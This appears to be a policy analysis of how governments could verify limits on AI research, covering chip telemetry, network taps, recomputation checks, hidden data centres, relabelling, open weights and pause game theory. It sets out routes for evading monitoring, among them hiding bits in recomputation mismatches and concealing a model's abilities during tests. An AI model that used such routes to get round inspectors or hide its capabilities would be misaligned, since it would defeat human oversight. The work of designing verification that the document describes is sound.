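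Training also needs more memory, because the chip has to store changes to the weights as well as the weights. Chips already report their memory use, power and activity. A classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) correctly identified 98–100% of unfamiliar workloads on machines with several chips, provided nobody had tampered with the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks in memory and timing delays for signs of activity that inspectors can see even when they don't trust the chip's software.

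These results are much more encouraging for a cap on large training runs than for a limit on research. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the permitted workload includes four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which together use a tenth of peak power. Experiments that stayed within that tenth would look normal, even though the AI Futures Project's two floors would let a company use only 5% of its compute for capability research. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test experiments either, and they acknowledge that experiments may look different from both training and inference in production.

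### Network taps and recomputation

Inspectors can get much stronger evidence by re-running a sample of the company's work. Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how two rival governments could do this without trusting each other's chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices called network taps on every cable that carries information in or out of the cluster. If a customer asks a model to repair some payment software, for example, a tap copies the request and the answer and turns them into hashes, fingerprints like those on an approved-model list. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the company keeps the text and a list of what each piece of traffic was.

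Months later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The company has to put the matching text, and the model and settings it says it used, into an isolated computing room in its own data centre. A computer that the company trusts and another that the inspectors trust both run the model again. If everything matches on both computers, the inspectors learn only that the sample passed.

If the company can't produce text that matches the hash, it fails the check. If the text matches but the model gives a different answer, the company may have lied about the work, or the equipment may have made an error. Cankaya leaves it to negotiators to decide how to investigate. They would need to decide this in advance, since a company could otherwise blame every failed check on an equipment error.

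Re-running a model may not reproduce its output exactly, because models sample words partly at random and different chips round numbers slightly differently. *DiFR* (2025) removes most of the randomness by having both runs start from the same random seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to check every token of an answer in parallel, which is much faster than generating it again. Some mismatches remain, and each could carry up to about 17 bits of hidden information if the model chooses from 100,000 tokens.

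Random checks work better for a compute limit than for session logs that people have to read. People can't closely read the 23,000 or so sessions needed to find a rare breach, but Cankaya expects software to screen millions of pieces of work a day.

Both governments also have to believe that the equipment works as claimed. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore gives each side its own computers and connects them with simple optical parts that both sides can inspect under a microscope, such as fused glass fibres that split a signal in two.

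### Refitting a data centre for inference only

Governments could require companies to change some data centres to make large training runs impractical, instead of watching for training. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing the machines into "pods" with only enough memory, storage and outside bandwidth to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates which changes governments could make securely with a year's preparation.

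| Change | Purpose | Feasible within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fast cables between racks | Cut traffic from about 400 gigabytes a second to 100 megabytes | Yes |
| Add bandwidth limiters | Cut it further, to about 100 kilobytes a second | Yes |
| Re-run a sample of outputs | Confirm that the traffic comes from the declared model | Probably |
| Wipe memory regularly | Delete any hidden model or training progress | Perhaps not |
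| Make chips prove what they are computing or storing | Leave little capacity for undeclared work | Probably, but not yet demonstrated robustly |

The 100-kilobyte limit is based on Google's traffic in late 2025. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100 equivalents, which is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second for a rack of 100. The limit would be high enough for text, but it would have blocked the image generation that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. Governments would also need an exception for loading a new model, which briefly exceeds any sensible limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the model to a server that the inspectors trust, where they can confirm that the model is allowed.

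Even a well-designed refit still allows some research. Limits on bandwidth between machines don't affect training inside one machine, and the overnight agent's 64 chips would fit inside a single 72-chip machine. Reinforcement learning is also hard to prevent because it is mostly generating and scoring practice answers, which is inference.

The forum post's author would be confident of a substantial slowdown only with much stricter checks, such as proof that at least 95% of the computing on inference servers is for the declared model. Nobody had demonstrated that level of accuracy when the post first appeared. The author later added that these checks seemed feasible at short notice after all, and expected prototypes of some of them within months.

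### Why research agents are the hard case

An agent that speeds up a training routine and an agent that repairs payment software can be copies of the same model on the same rack. Both read files and write tokens, so traffic, memory and power readings won't distinguish them. Re-running their work proves which model wrote the tokens but not what the tokens were for. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. He proposes having software read the sampled work, which again raises the difficulties of classifying what models read and write.

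Drafters could avoid some of this by requiring companies to keep research chips and customer chips in separate halls. Everything run in the research halls would count against the company's research allowance, including agents that schedule meetings or check invoices. In the customer halls, inspectors would only have to confirm that the answers went to genuine outside customers. This would be cruder than classifying each session, and the company could no longer move chips between research and customers from hour to hour. But inspectors would mostly count chips and trace cables, which they can do far more reliably than judge a session's purpose.

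### What the main assessments conclude

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, describe six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Governments may distrust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
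| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that declared work explains the total | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

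They argue that any one layer could verify compliance if fully developed, and that using several together would compensate for the weaknesses of each. With relatively little preparation, governments could set up the three layers that rely on people. A determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. These conclusions apply to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so they don't show that inspectors could verify a limit on small experiments.

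In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack and colleagues (2025) think governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments would have to install specialised verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides have checked, where they could analyse confidential information.

Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon. Most of the technical methods they describe need years of development, but inspectors with more access can often work without these methods. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years, then add it to existing chips to check the chips' work.

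The cost estimates cover individual parts of a monitoring system. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% as much as the centre itself, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much busier cables inside is harder. For the whole system, he aims to keep the cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The software monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built is cheaper still, at about two weeks' work for one engineer, but a company could easily make it report false figures.

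By late 2026 the technology was being tested in small pilots. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. Failures from that site will probably be more informative than another successful demonstration, because most experiments so far have used cooperative operators or fairly simple disguises.

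Other parts vary widely in how ready they are. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no production version of a certificate that would prove which model and input produced each answer. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can already build inference centres that protect models from foreign spies. Some of the components, such as links that carry data in only one direction, would also be useful for verification, but keeping spies out doesn't prove to a rival government what the chips are doing.

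### What auditors could confirm without new hardware

Auditors with good access could already count a company's chips and compare the number with its purchase records and electricity bills. They could use job records to see how many chip-hours each team used, and invoices to help confirm how much of the work was for customers. They could also choose jobs at random, read the code and ask the engineers who launched them what the jobs were for.

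This evidence would still depend heavily on records that the company controls. It should show whether a company had cut capability research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, because faking a change that large would mean falsifying job records, customer accounts and the work of many staff. Auditors would probably struggle to tell 5% from 7%. A domestic regulator that can punish false records might accept that margin of error, but a rival government probably wouldn't.

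## How each limit could be evaded

Auditors with good access can measure roughly what a declared data centre does, so a determined violator would do the forbidden work at another site or describe it as something else. Which method is realistic depends on the violator. Scher considers three kinds. A secret state programme is very good at security and may have data centres that inspectors don't know about. A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, is very good at AI research and generally obeys the law. Small independent groups, such as rogue academics, have few resources and perhaps an ideological motive. Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI.

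The table gives a rough judgement of how much each route would undermine each limit if it were the only limit in place. "Defeats" means the forbidden research could continue on a useful scale. "Weakens" means the route works only for a time, in part, or in combination with another route.

| Route | Mainly open to | Capability limit | Use restriction | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centre | States; small groups on a small scale | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats |
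| Weights kept or stolen from before the agreement | States, companies | Defeats | Weakens | Little effect |
| Open-weight models | All three | Defeats, up to the level of the best released model | Weakens | Little effect |
| Hiding a model's ability in tests | States, companies | Defeats | Little effect | Little effect |
| Relabelling research as customer service or safety work | Companies | Little effect | Defeats | Weakens |
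| Splitting a company into several | Companies | Little effect | Weakens | Defeats a cap on each company |
| Stockpiling data before the rule starts | States, companies | Little effect | Weakens for a time | Weakens for a time |
| Moving work to a country outside the agreement | Companies, small groups | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats |

### Hidden data centres

A hidden data centre defeats all three limits because inspectors can't test models, read logs or count chips at a site they don't know about. Scher calls this the hardest challenge in verifying research restrictions.

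Large sites are much easier to find than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites by their number of H100s or equivalent chips. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips draws about 1 megawatt, and its chillers look like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

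The evidence for a cut-off near 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from one program that searches satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, they can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite images as one layer of verification among several. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also question suppliers, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

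Inspectors could also start from the number of chips in the world and look for the missing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. In a forum post, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents would escape monitoring under its draft agreement. The post's author stresses that nobody knows the real number. It should fall as chips wear out, but he knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

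A state could also spread its chips over many sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips, which uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes. If methods for training across distant sites improve, twenty of these sites could do the work of one with 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart assume that a 30% higher cost wouldn't deter a state. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network of tens of thousands of much smaller sites and argues that some of the technicians who visit them would reveal it. That argument is convincing for a huge training run on tiny sites, but weaker for twenty larger sites. It is weaker still for research, because small experiments don't have to exchange data with each other, so a team could run forty variants of a training routine in forty different buildings.

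A more exotic way to evade a limit would be to put a data centre underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling seem manageable, but large clusters constantly need people to reseat connectors and replace parts. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 would have one about every two days. A failed small experiment also costs much less than a failed frontier run, so maintenance is a smaller obstacle to secret small-scale research than to secret frontier training.

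A state with 1,000 chips has little reason to hide them in the sea. It would need pressure vessels, which only a few known shipyards can build, and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, most of which observers can track. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely.

### Models that already exist

Old models are a serious problem for a capability limit, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a government that deleted every copy could not prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

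A capability limit works best if it starts before anyone has trained a model above it. If it starts later, every state that holds such a model has to trust the others when they say they have deleted theirs. Theft makes this worse. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security.

Old weights weaken a use restriction less than a capability limit, because a use restriction lets companies keep their models. A stolen copy helps a thief evade the restriction only if the thief also has unmonitored chips, since a monitored data centre would log what the model did. Chips that run a stolen model still count towards a compute limit, but a good model makes each uncounted chip more useful, so the same gap in the chip register does more harm.

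Open-weight models have similar effects without theft, which makes them the easiest route for small groups. How much they help depends on how good they are at research. Import AI (2026) reports results from PostTrainBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems improve an open-weight model's performance. Within about a year, scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 and 34.1% for Opus 5. Locus, a research system that uses Opus 5, reached 44.7%. With more compute, the models it trained did better overall than the developers' own tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B.

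Claude's weights are not public, but the results suggest that someone who stole a model as good as Opus 5 could use it to improve open models with little expert help. This evidence is limited, because Qwen3-1.7B is a tiny model and improving a benchmark score is the kind of well-specified task that suits agents.

### What a known company could do

A company with thousands of employees would struggle to keep a second data centre secret, so it would more likely exploit definitions. Relabelling work doesn't help evade a capability limit, but it alone can be enough to evade a use restriction. The company could call an agent's work on the training routine safety research, or a project for a friendly customer, and the inspector would have to prove otherwise.

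Relabelling leaves more traces under a compute limit. felipecalerof suggests roughly estimating a company's research compute by subtracting the compute that serves customers from its total. A company could defeat this check by booking research as inference, but it would then need fake customers or customers who pass the results back. He notes that a large training run is harder to disguise, which is one reason for his backstop on single runs. Small experiments and research agents would be easier to pass off as customer work.

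Splitting a company works best against a compute cap or tax that applies to each company separately. In the invented tax example, a company that used 90 units of research compute paid $55 million in tax. If it split into three companies that used 30 units each, they would pay nothing, and each would have its own cap of 100 units. Splitting works less well against a percentage floor. If 70% of a company's compute has to serve customers, a new company that does only research breaks the rule immediately, unless small companies are exempt.

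A company could also evade a use restriction by splitting up. If the nine-month rule binds only the company that trained a model, a sister company could buy access to the newest model and do the research itself. The rule should therefore apply to the model, whoever uses it.

Stockpiling gives a company a temporary advantage. In the earlier example of a trillion tokens of worked solutions, a company that generated the data before the limit began would have to fit only the training, less than a quarter of the computation, into its allowance. It would also keep the output of a model that a use restriction might later bar it from using for research. But the data runs out, and its quality stays at the level of the models that wrote it. States could also stockpile chips, which, if hidden, would stay useful for longer than old data. Barnett warns that states might do this if they expect a ban.

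Moving to a country outside the agreement would evade every limit, because that country has no duty to enforce them. Barnett points out that tracking researchers would fail if they moved to states that refuse to cooperate. A company would find it harder to escape by moving, because its home government can hold it responsible for its foreign subsidiaries. Researchers could also stay at home and rent chips abroad, or a country outside the agreement could rent chips from a member. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing.

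A commenter on MIRI's post asks what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying unwanted chips and hiring AI researchers. The author replies that member states would crack down on smuggling and that few people have the necessary skills, but he concedes that the problem isn't trivial. Unlike a crackdown on smuggling, the shortage of skills would help protect a compute limit only while research still needs skilled people.

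### One hidden cluster under three regimes

Suppose a state put 1,000 H100s in an ordinary-looking building before any agreement began. They would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and make up about one in 20,000 of the chips in Epoch's count. At the chip speed in the overnight example, they could repeat the agent's night of experiments in about half an hour. In 29 days they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban on training runs. If the trend in Barnett's earlier study of 36 innovations continues, 1,000 H100s will match the hardware behind the median innovation in 2028.

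Without a capable model, the state needs experts to use the cluster well. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, and MIRI's post guesses that if the top 500 stopped, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. Inspectors could interview people in a group that small, and other governments might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. The state could train its own model, but training one the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take the cluster almost four months, and the state could download DeepSeek-R1 instead.

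A state with a capable model can use its cluster to run AI researchers as well as their experiments. Suppose it runs agents on 500 of its 1,000 chips, and each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, a tenth of the rate in the earlier example of serving DeepSeek-R1. At 41 tokens a second for each agent, that is about 12,000 agents, more than OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. The other 500 chips could run only about 23 sets of experiments a day, each the size of the overnight set, so each agent would get one about every 17 months. The state would do better to run far fewer agents and many more experiments. How much the shortage of experiments slows the research depends on how well careful reasoning can replace testing.

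Scher concludes that a violator needs both experts and compute until models are good enough at research, after which "only compute is needed". Replacing the experts would also make a secret programme harder to discover, because whistleblowers, interviews and the recruitment of well-known scientists are among the best ways to find one, and all of them depend on people. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Scher and colleagues believed that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI would make it less effective.

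AI agents still depend on people's research judgement, so a secret programme in late 2026 would probably need a few good researchers instead of a few hundred, plus technicians to maintain the building. Inspectors would still find such a programme much harder to detect, because a dozen people can keep a secret better than several hundred can.

The three regimes treat the same building very differently.

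| Regime | Without a capable model | With a capable model | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | People may use the cluster for research, but training a model above the level is a breach | Holding the model is a breach, whatever it does | Staff, leaked weights, or a search that finds the model |
| Use restriction | People may use the cluster for research | Holding the model is lawful, but using it for research is a breach | Staff, or new methods that no session log explains |
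| Compute limit | The undeclared cluster is a breach | The undeclared cluster is a breach, and does more research | Staff, gaps in chip records, supplier records, or a site inspection |

The table assumes that the compute limit requires the state to declare all clusters above 16 H100s, as the draft treaty does. Inspectors who find the building have then proved the violation. Under a capability limit, they must also find the model and show what it can do, and under a use restriction they must show what it did. The operators would have a strong reason to delete the evidence first. Inspectors would have no reason to search for chips under either of those regimes unless its drafters added a duty to declare them.

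The compute limit is therefore the most likely to expose the cluster, but its chance of doing so may still be low. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between about 1,300 and 30,000 known data centres draw more than 1 megawatt, not counting other buildings such as hotels and cold stores. An unusual electricity bill could support a suspicion about one building, but inspectors couldn't use it to find that building among all those in a country. They would depend mainly on purchase records and informants.

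### When secret results have to grow

The best reply to this pessimism is that a state could discover a method on a small cluster but couldn't make full use of it there. At the speed assumed above, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly eight years on 1,000 chips. It would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, but most clusters that large would be monitored. Many ideas also fail at larger scale, so the state would want big clusters to find out which of its discoveries still work there.

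Inspectors would have a second chance to detect secret research, because a reviewer would check the code for any training run above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips. Under the scheme in MIRI's post, the list of approved methods would start with all the major known ones, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research even if inspectors never found where it was done. Scher considers this review especially valuable because it cuts secret projects off from the largest supply of chips.

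Examiners would check a capability limit by testing the finished model. Scher suggests that examiners look for improvements that the declared compute and methods don't explain. Finding one would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because nobody can accurately predict how good a model should be. Examiners would also need access to the model, which a secret programme wouldn't give them. Under a use restriction, a reviewer would have to work out whether people or agents invented a new method, and couldn't tell from the code alone.

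The reply has limits even where the review works perfectly. Scher acknowledges that it can't stop a state from using a secret method in its own secret data centres. Some discoveries also don't need a large training run. Better software for coordinating agents, or further training of an existing open model, could be useful on the 1,000 chips alone. The review may also miss an improvement that lies in the training data, because the code can look ordinary.

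One of the questions for AI verification in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. A review held when a state scales up a method comes after the research has succeeded. Inspectors can stop the scaled-up run, but the state would still know the method and could save it until the agreement ends or collapses.

To reduce the uncertainty, authorities could run a closely supervised project with as many chips as they think a secret one might have, and see how far it gets. MIRI's post leaves open whether this is a good idea. It would resemble the tests that security teams run on their own systems, but it would also mean doing the dangerous research to learn whether someone else could.

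Better methods also reduce the need for large clusters. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ after five years, and the hidden cluster could train it in 12 days. Any hidden cluster that keeps operating speeds up this decline, at least for its owner.

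## What each limit costs to enforce and how long it lasts

The cost of enforcing a limit depends mostly on what inspectors have to watch. A capability limit requires them to judge what models can do, a use restriction requires them to follow the work models do, and a compute limit requires them to track chips.

### Sites, people, models and sessions

Chips are the easiest of these to watch, because most of them are in a few large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works on that scale, monitoring over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. But the number of sites rises quickly as the threshold falls. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, and the draft treaty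 covers any cluster of more than 16. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into larger monitored sites and use them remotely. This would leave inspectors fewer buildings to visit, but someone would first have to find every owner.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

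If a limit also covers research by people, inspectors have to watch researchers. Scher estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of them, a number that would rise to tens of millions if it included every software engineer and chip-company employee. Interviewing 30,000 people twice a year for two hours each time would take 120,000 hours a year, enough work for about 75 full-time interviewers, which is affordable. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would itself cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

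A capability limit requires checking far fewer items than a use restriction. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. But experts must assess each model, and reassess it whenever someone fine-tunes it or builds better tools around it. The difficulty with a use restriction is the volume of text to check, since the agents at Anthropic alone write around 10¹¹ tokens a day.

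| | Capability limit | Use restriction | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors watch | 50–100 large models by mid-2025, plus later models and versions | Every session at every covered company | Hundreds of large sites, or tens of thousands with a low threshold |
| Set-up time | Unknown, since no test can yet prove that a model lacks an ability | Short for auditors and staff statements, longer for proof that classifiers see everything | 120 days to register and gather chips, 2–5 years for secure monitoring on the chip |
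| Judgement required | High, in choosing tests and interpreting failures | High, in deciding what counts as AI research | Low for counting chips, higher for research compute |
| Lawful activity caught | General coding models | Routine engineering at AI companies | Harmless training and experiments above the threshold |

The set-up times for chips come from Scher and colleagues. They think governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. They estimate that monitoring able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years, though weaker versions might be ready in months.

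A capability limit restricts more lawful activity than the other two, because nobody knows how to remove a model's research skill without also damaging its general coding skill. A compute limit is probably the cheapest to enforce at first, but its cost rises over time. Better methods reduce the computation that dangerous work needs, so the authority has to lower its threshold and monitor more sites.

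### Objections and replies

Slowing AI research delays any benefits of better models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats this as a trade between two risks of death. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend human life, everyone who dies while waiting for it misses out on that longer life. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, puts the background death rate at about 0.75% a year, or 60 million people out of 8 billion. He also assumes a 0.1% annual chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war, destroys civilisation or permanently ruins its future.

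On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile to someone who counts only people alive today if it reduces the risk from AI by roughly 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, 0.1 points is enough. Suppose the first year of a slowdown cut the risk from 20% to 15%, and the fifth cut it from 8% to 7.5%. The first year would be worthwhile on both views, but the fifth would be worthwhile only to someone focused on long-term survival. Bostrom concludes that at most a few years of delay are worthwhile. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and thinks at least a few years, and possibly many more, would be worthwhile.

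This calculation assumes that a limit delays all the benefits. Fist and Khan of IFP reply that innovation elsewhere needn't slow if companies move staff and compute into spreading existing AI. Their reply works well for a use restriction or a minimum share of compute for customers, but less well for a capability limit, which takes the best models away from everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would forgo useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead.

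Another objection is that enforcement means surveillance of legitimate research. Scher's list includes official review of some papers before publication and a ban on scientists in high-risk fields working in public code repositories. He suggests safeguards. For example, an international judge accepted by the host country could approve searches, and a researcher's own government could oversee interviews. These would help most in countries with independent courts, because elsewhere the researcher's own government may be the main threat. A compute limit needs the least of this surveillance because power meters don't record the content of research, although a search for hidden sites would still rely on informants and intelligence agencies.

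A government could also enforce a limit mainly against companies it dislikes. The risk is greater where officials have more discretion. An official reviewing millions of sessions could find something suspicious at any company, whereas a company can dispute a chip count with its own records. Uniform thresholds, published findings and a right of appeal would reduce the risk. Carlsmith worries more broadly that international restraint tends to concentrate control over AI in a few hands. Fist and Khan point out that unrestricted research can concentrate power too, because faster progress would widen the gap between companies' internal models and public ones.

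Sceptics argue that progress is too slow or too uncertain to justify any limit. Fist and Khan agree that the evidence on whether automation speeds up progress is unclear, and think that a shortage of compute or data could keep growth at its current rate. But they also cite a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. They propose agreeing on thresholds in advance. A sceptic who expects companies never to reach a threshold loses little by accepting it. Fist and Khan also warn that unprepared politicians might react to a crisis with something much cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Their case is a good argument for reporting and preparation, but a weaker one for imposing a limit now.

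### Overhang

Overhang, the unused progress that builds up under a limit, can grow quickly. Suppose a treaty bans larger training runs for one year. If a company's total computing power grows 3.3-fold in that time and better methods cut the computation needed to a third, the company can train with about ten times as much effective compute when the ban ends. After a two-year ban at the same rates, the factor is nearly 100. The company can then jump straight to a much stronger model, without the smaller steps that would have given everyone time to adjust.

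felipecalerof uses a six-month training pause to show why timing matters. When the pause ends, capabilities rise faster than they would have otherwise, though they don't fully catch up with their original path. If this rebound happens just as AI is becoming dangerous, society has less time to prepare when preparation is most useful. Overhang also makes enforcement harder during the limit, because more people can afford to exceed the ceiling and each of them would gain more by doing so.

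A capability limit probably builds the most overhang, since companies can keep buying chips and improving methods while they can't train the models that would use them. A ban on large training runs has a similar effect if research continues. A cap on research compute slows improvement in methods, but a company could switch its customer chips to research on the day the cap ends. A complete ban on using AI for research would leave increasingly capable agents ready to start research when the ban ends. The nine-month rule builds less overhang because it holds back only models from the last nine months.

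A cap that rises gradually releases some of the overhang along the way, as a tax does. Drafters could instead restrict the inputs, but felipecalerof expects stopping new chip factories or academic research to be very costly. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two would cap chip production.

### How long a pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop capability research but continue safety research, and either could secretly break the agreement. In the model, a follower that cheats takes 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. It needs more than six months because most of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to copy as it gets closer.

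The visible gap between the countries stays the same during the pause, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme therefore closes the gap faster the later it starts. The follower catches up in 8.61 months if it starts a year into the pause and in 5.74 months if it starts after two years, and the leader has only that long to notice and respond.

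Gan then asks whether monitoring can be good enough to deter cheating and still cheap enough for both countries to accept. On an arbitrary scale, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if it does. If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, they catch a cheat within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

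m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383,

which means a 32% chance of getting caught in time. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 0.0556. Together, these conditions require a response window of at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

| Case | Gain from cooperating | Window needed (months) | Cooperation possible until |
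|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5 | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 1.6 | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 1.5 | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 1.5 | 13.79 | Never |

In the second case, safety research lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cooperation more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The 31.8 months in the third case instead reflects the length of Gan's pause, which is due to end after 36 months. From month 31.8, a country that cheats no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends. Cheaper monitoring therefore protects the agreement for as long as the model applies.

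These dates are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and small changes move the dates a lot. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the baseline falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement can't begin at the baseline monitoring cost. The general result, that the time to respond shrinks if compute grows during a pause and nothing else changes, is more robust. Capping chip production would slow that decline.

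Gan also assumes that a country gains by cheating if nobody responds, which Carlsmith disputes. In Carlsmith's example, a country that rushes to build superintelligence alone runs a 50% risk of extinction, against 10% if nobody rushes, so a rational government might hold back even without monitoring. Gan sets the risk of catastrophe from cheating at 20%. Raising it to 50% cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.7, below the 2.5 for cooperating. The need for monitoring therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe a secret advance would be.

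Gan also simulated what happens when only the leading country limits itself and its rival keeps racing. A rule that delays the use of new models for research raises the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 87%. Minimum shares of compute for other uses, which reserve 25% for safety and leave 5% for capability research, lower it to 41%. The AI Futures Project saw an advantage in its nine-month rule slowing progress most at high capability, but in Gan's simulation, this is when a racing rival can catch up with dangerous models of its own.

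Those figures assume that the danger ends once either country finishes. If both continue to the end, the risk is 99% with no limit, 97% with the age rule and 86% with the minimum shares. The case against the age rule therefore depends on that assumption, but the minimum shares do better in both cases.

### The cost of waiting

Barnett argues that a government that responds to these uncertainties by waiting for better evidence or monitoring may lose the ability to impose a limit at all. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. They include more efficient methods, new approaches to AI, and the creation or release of dangerous models, among which he counts models that can automate AI research. Until dangerous models exist, governments can concentrate on large training runs. Afterwards, they have to monitor every small cluster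 that could run one, which would be far more expensive and intrusive.

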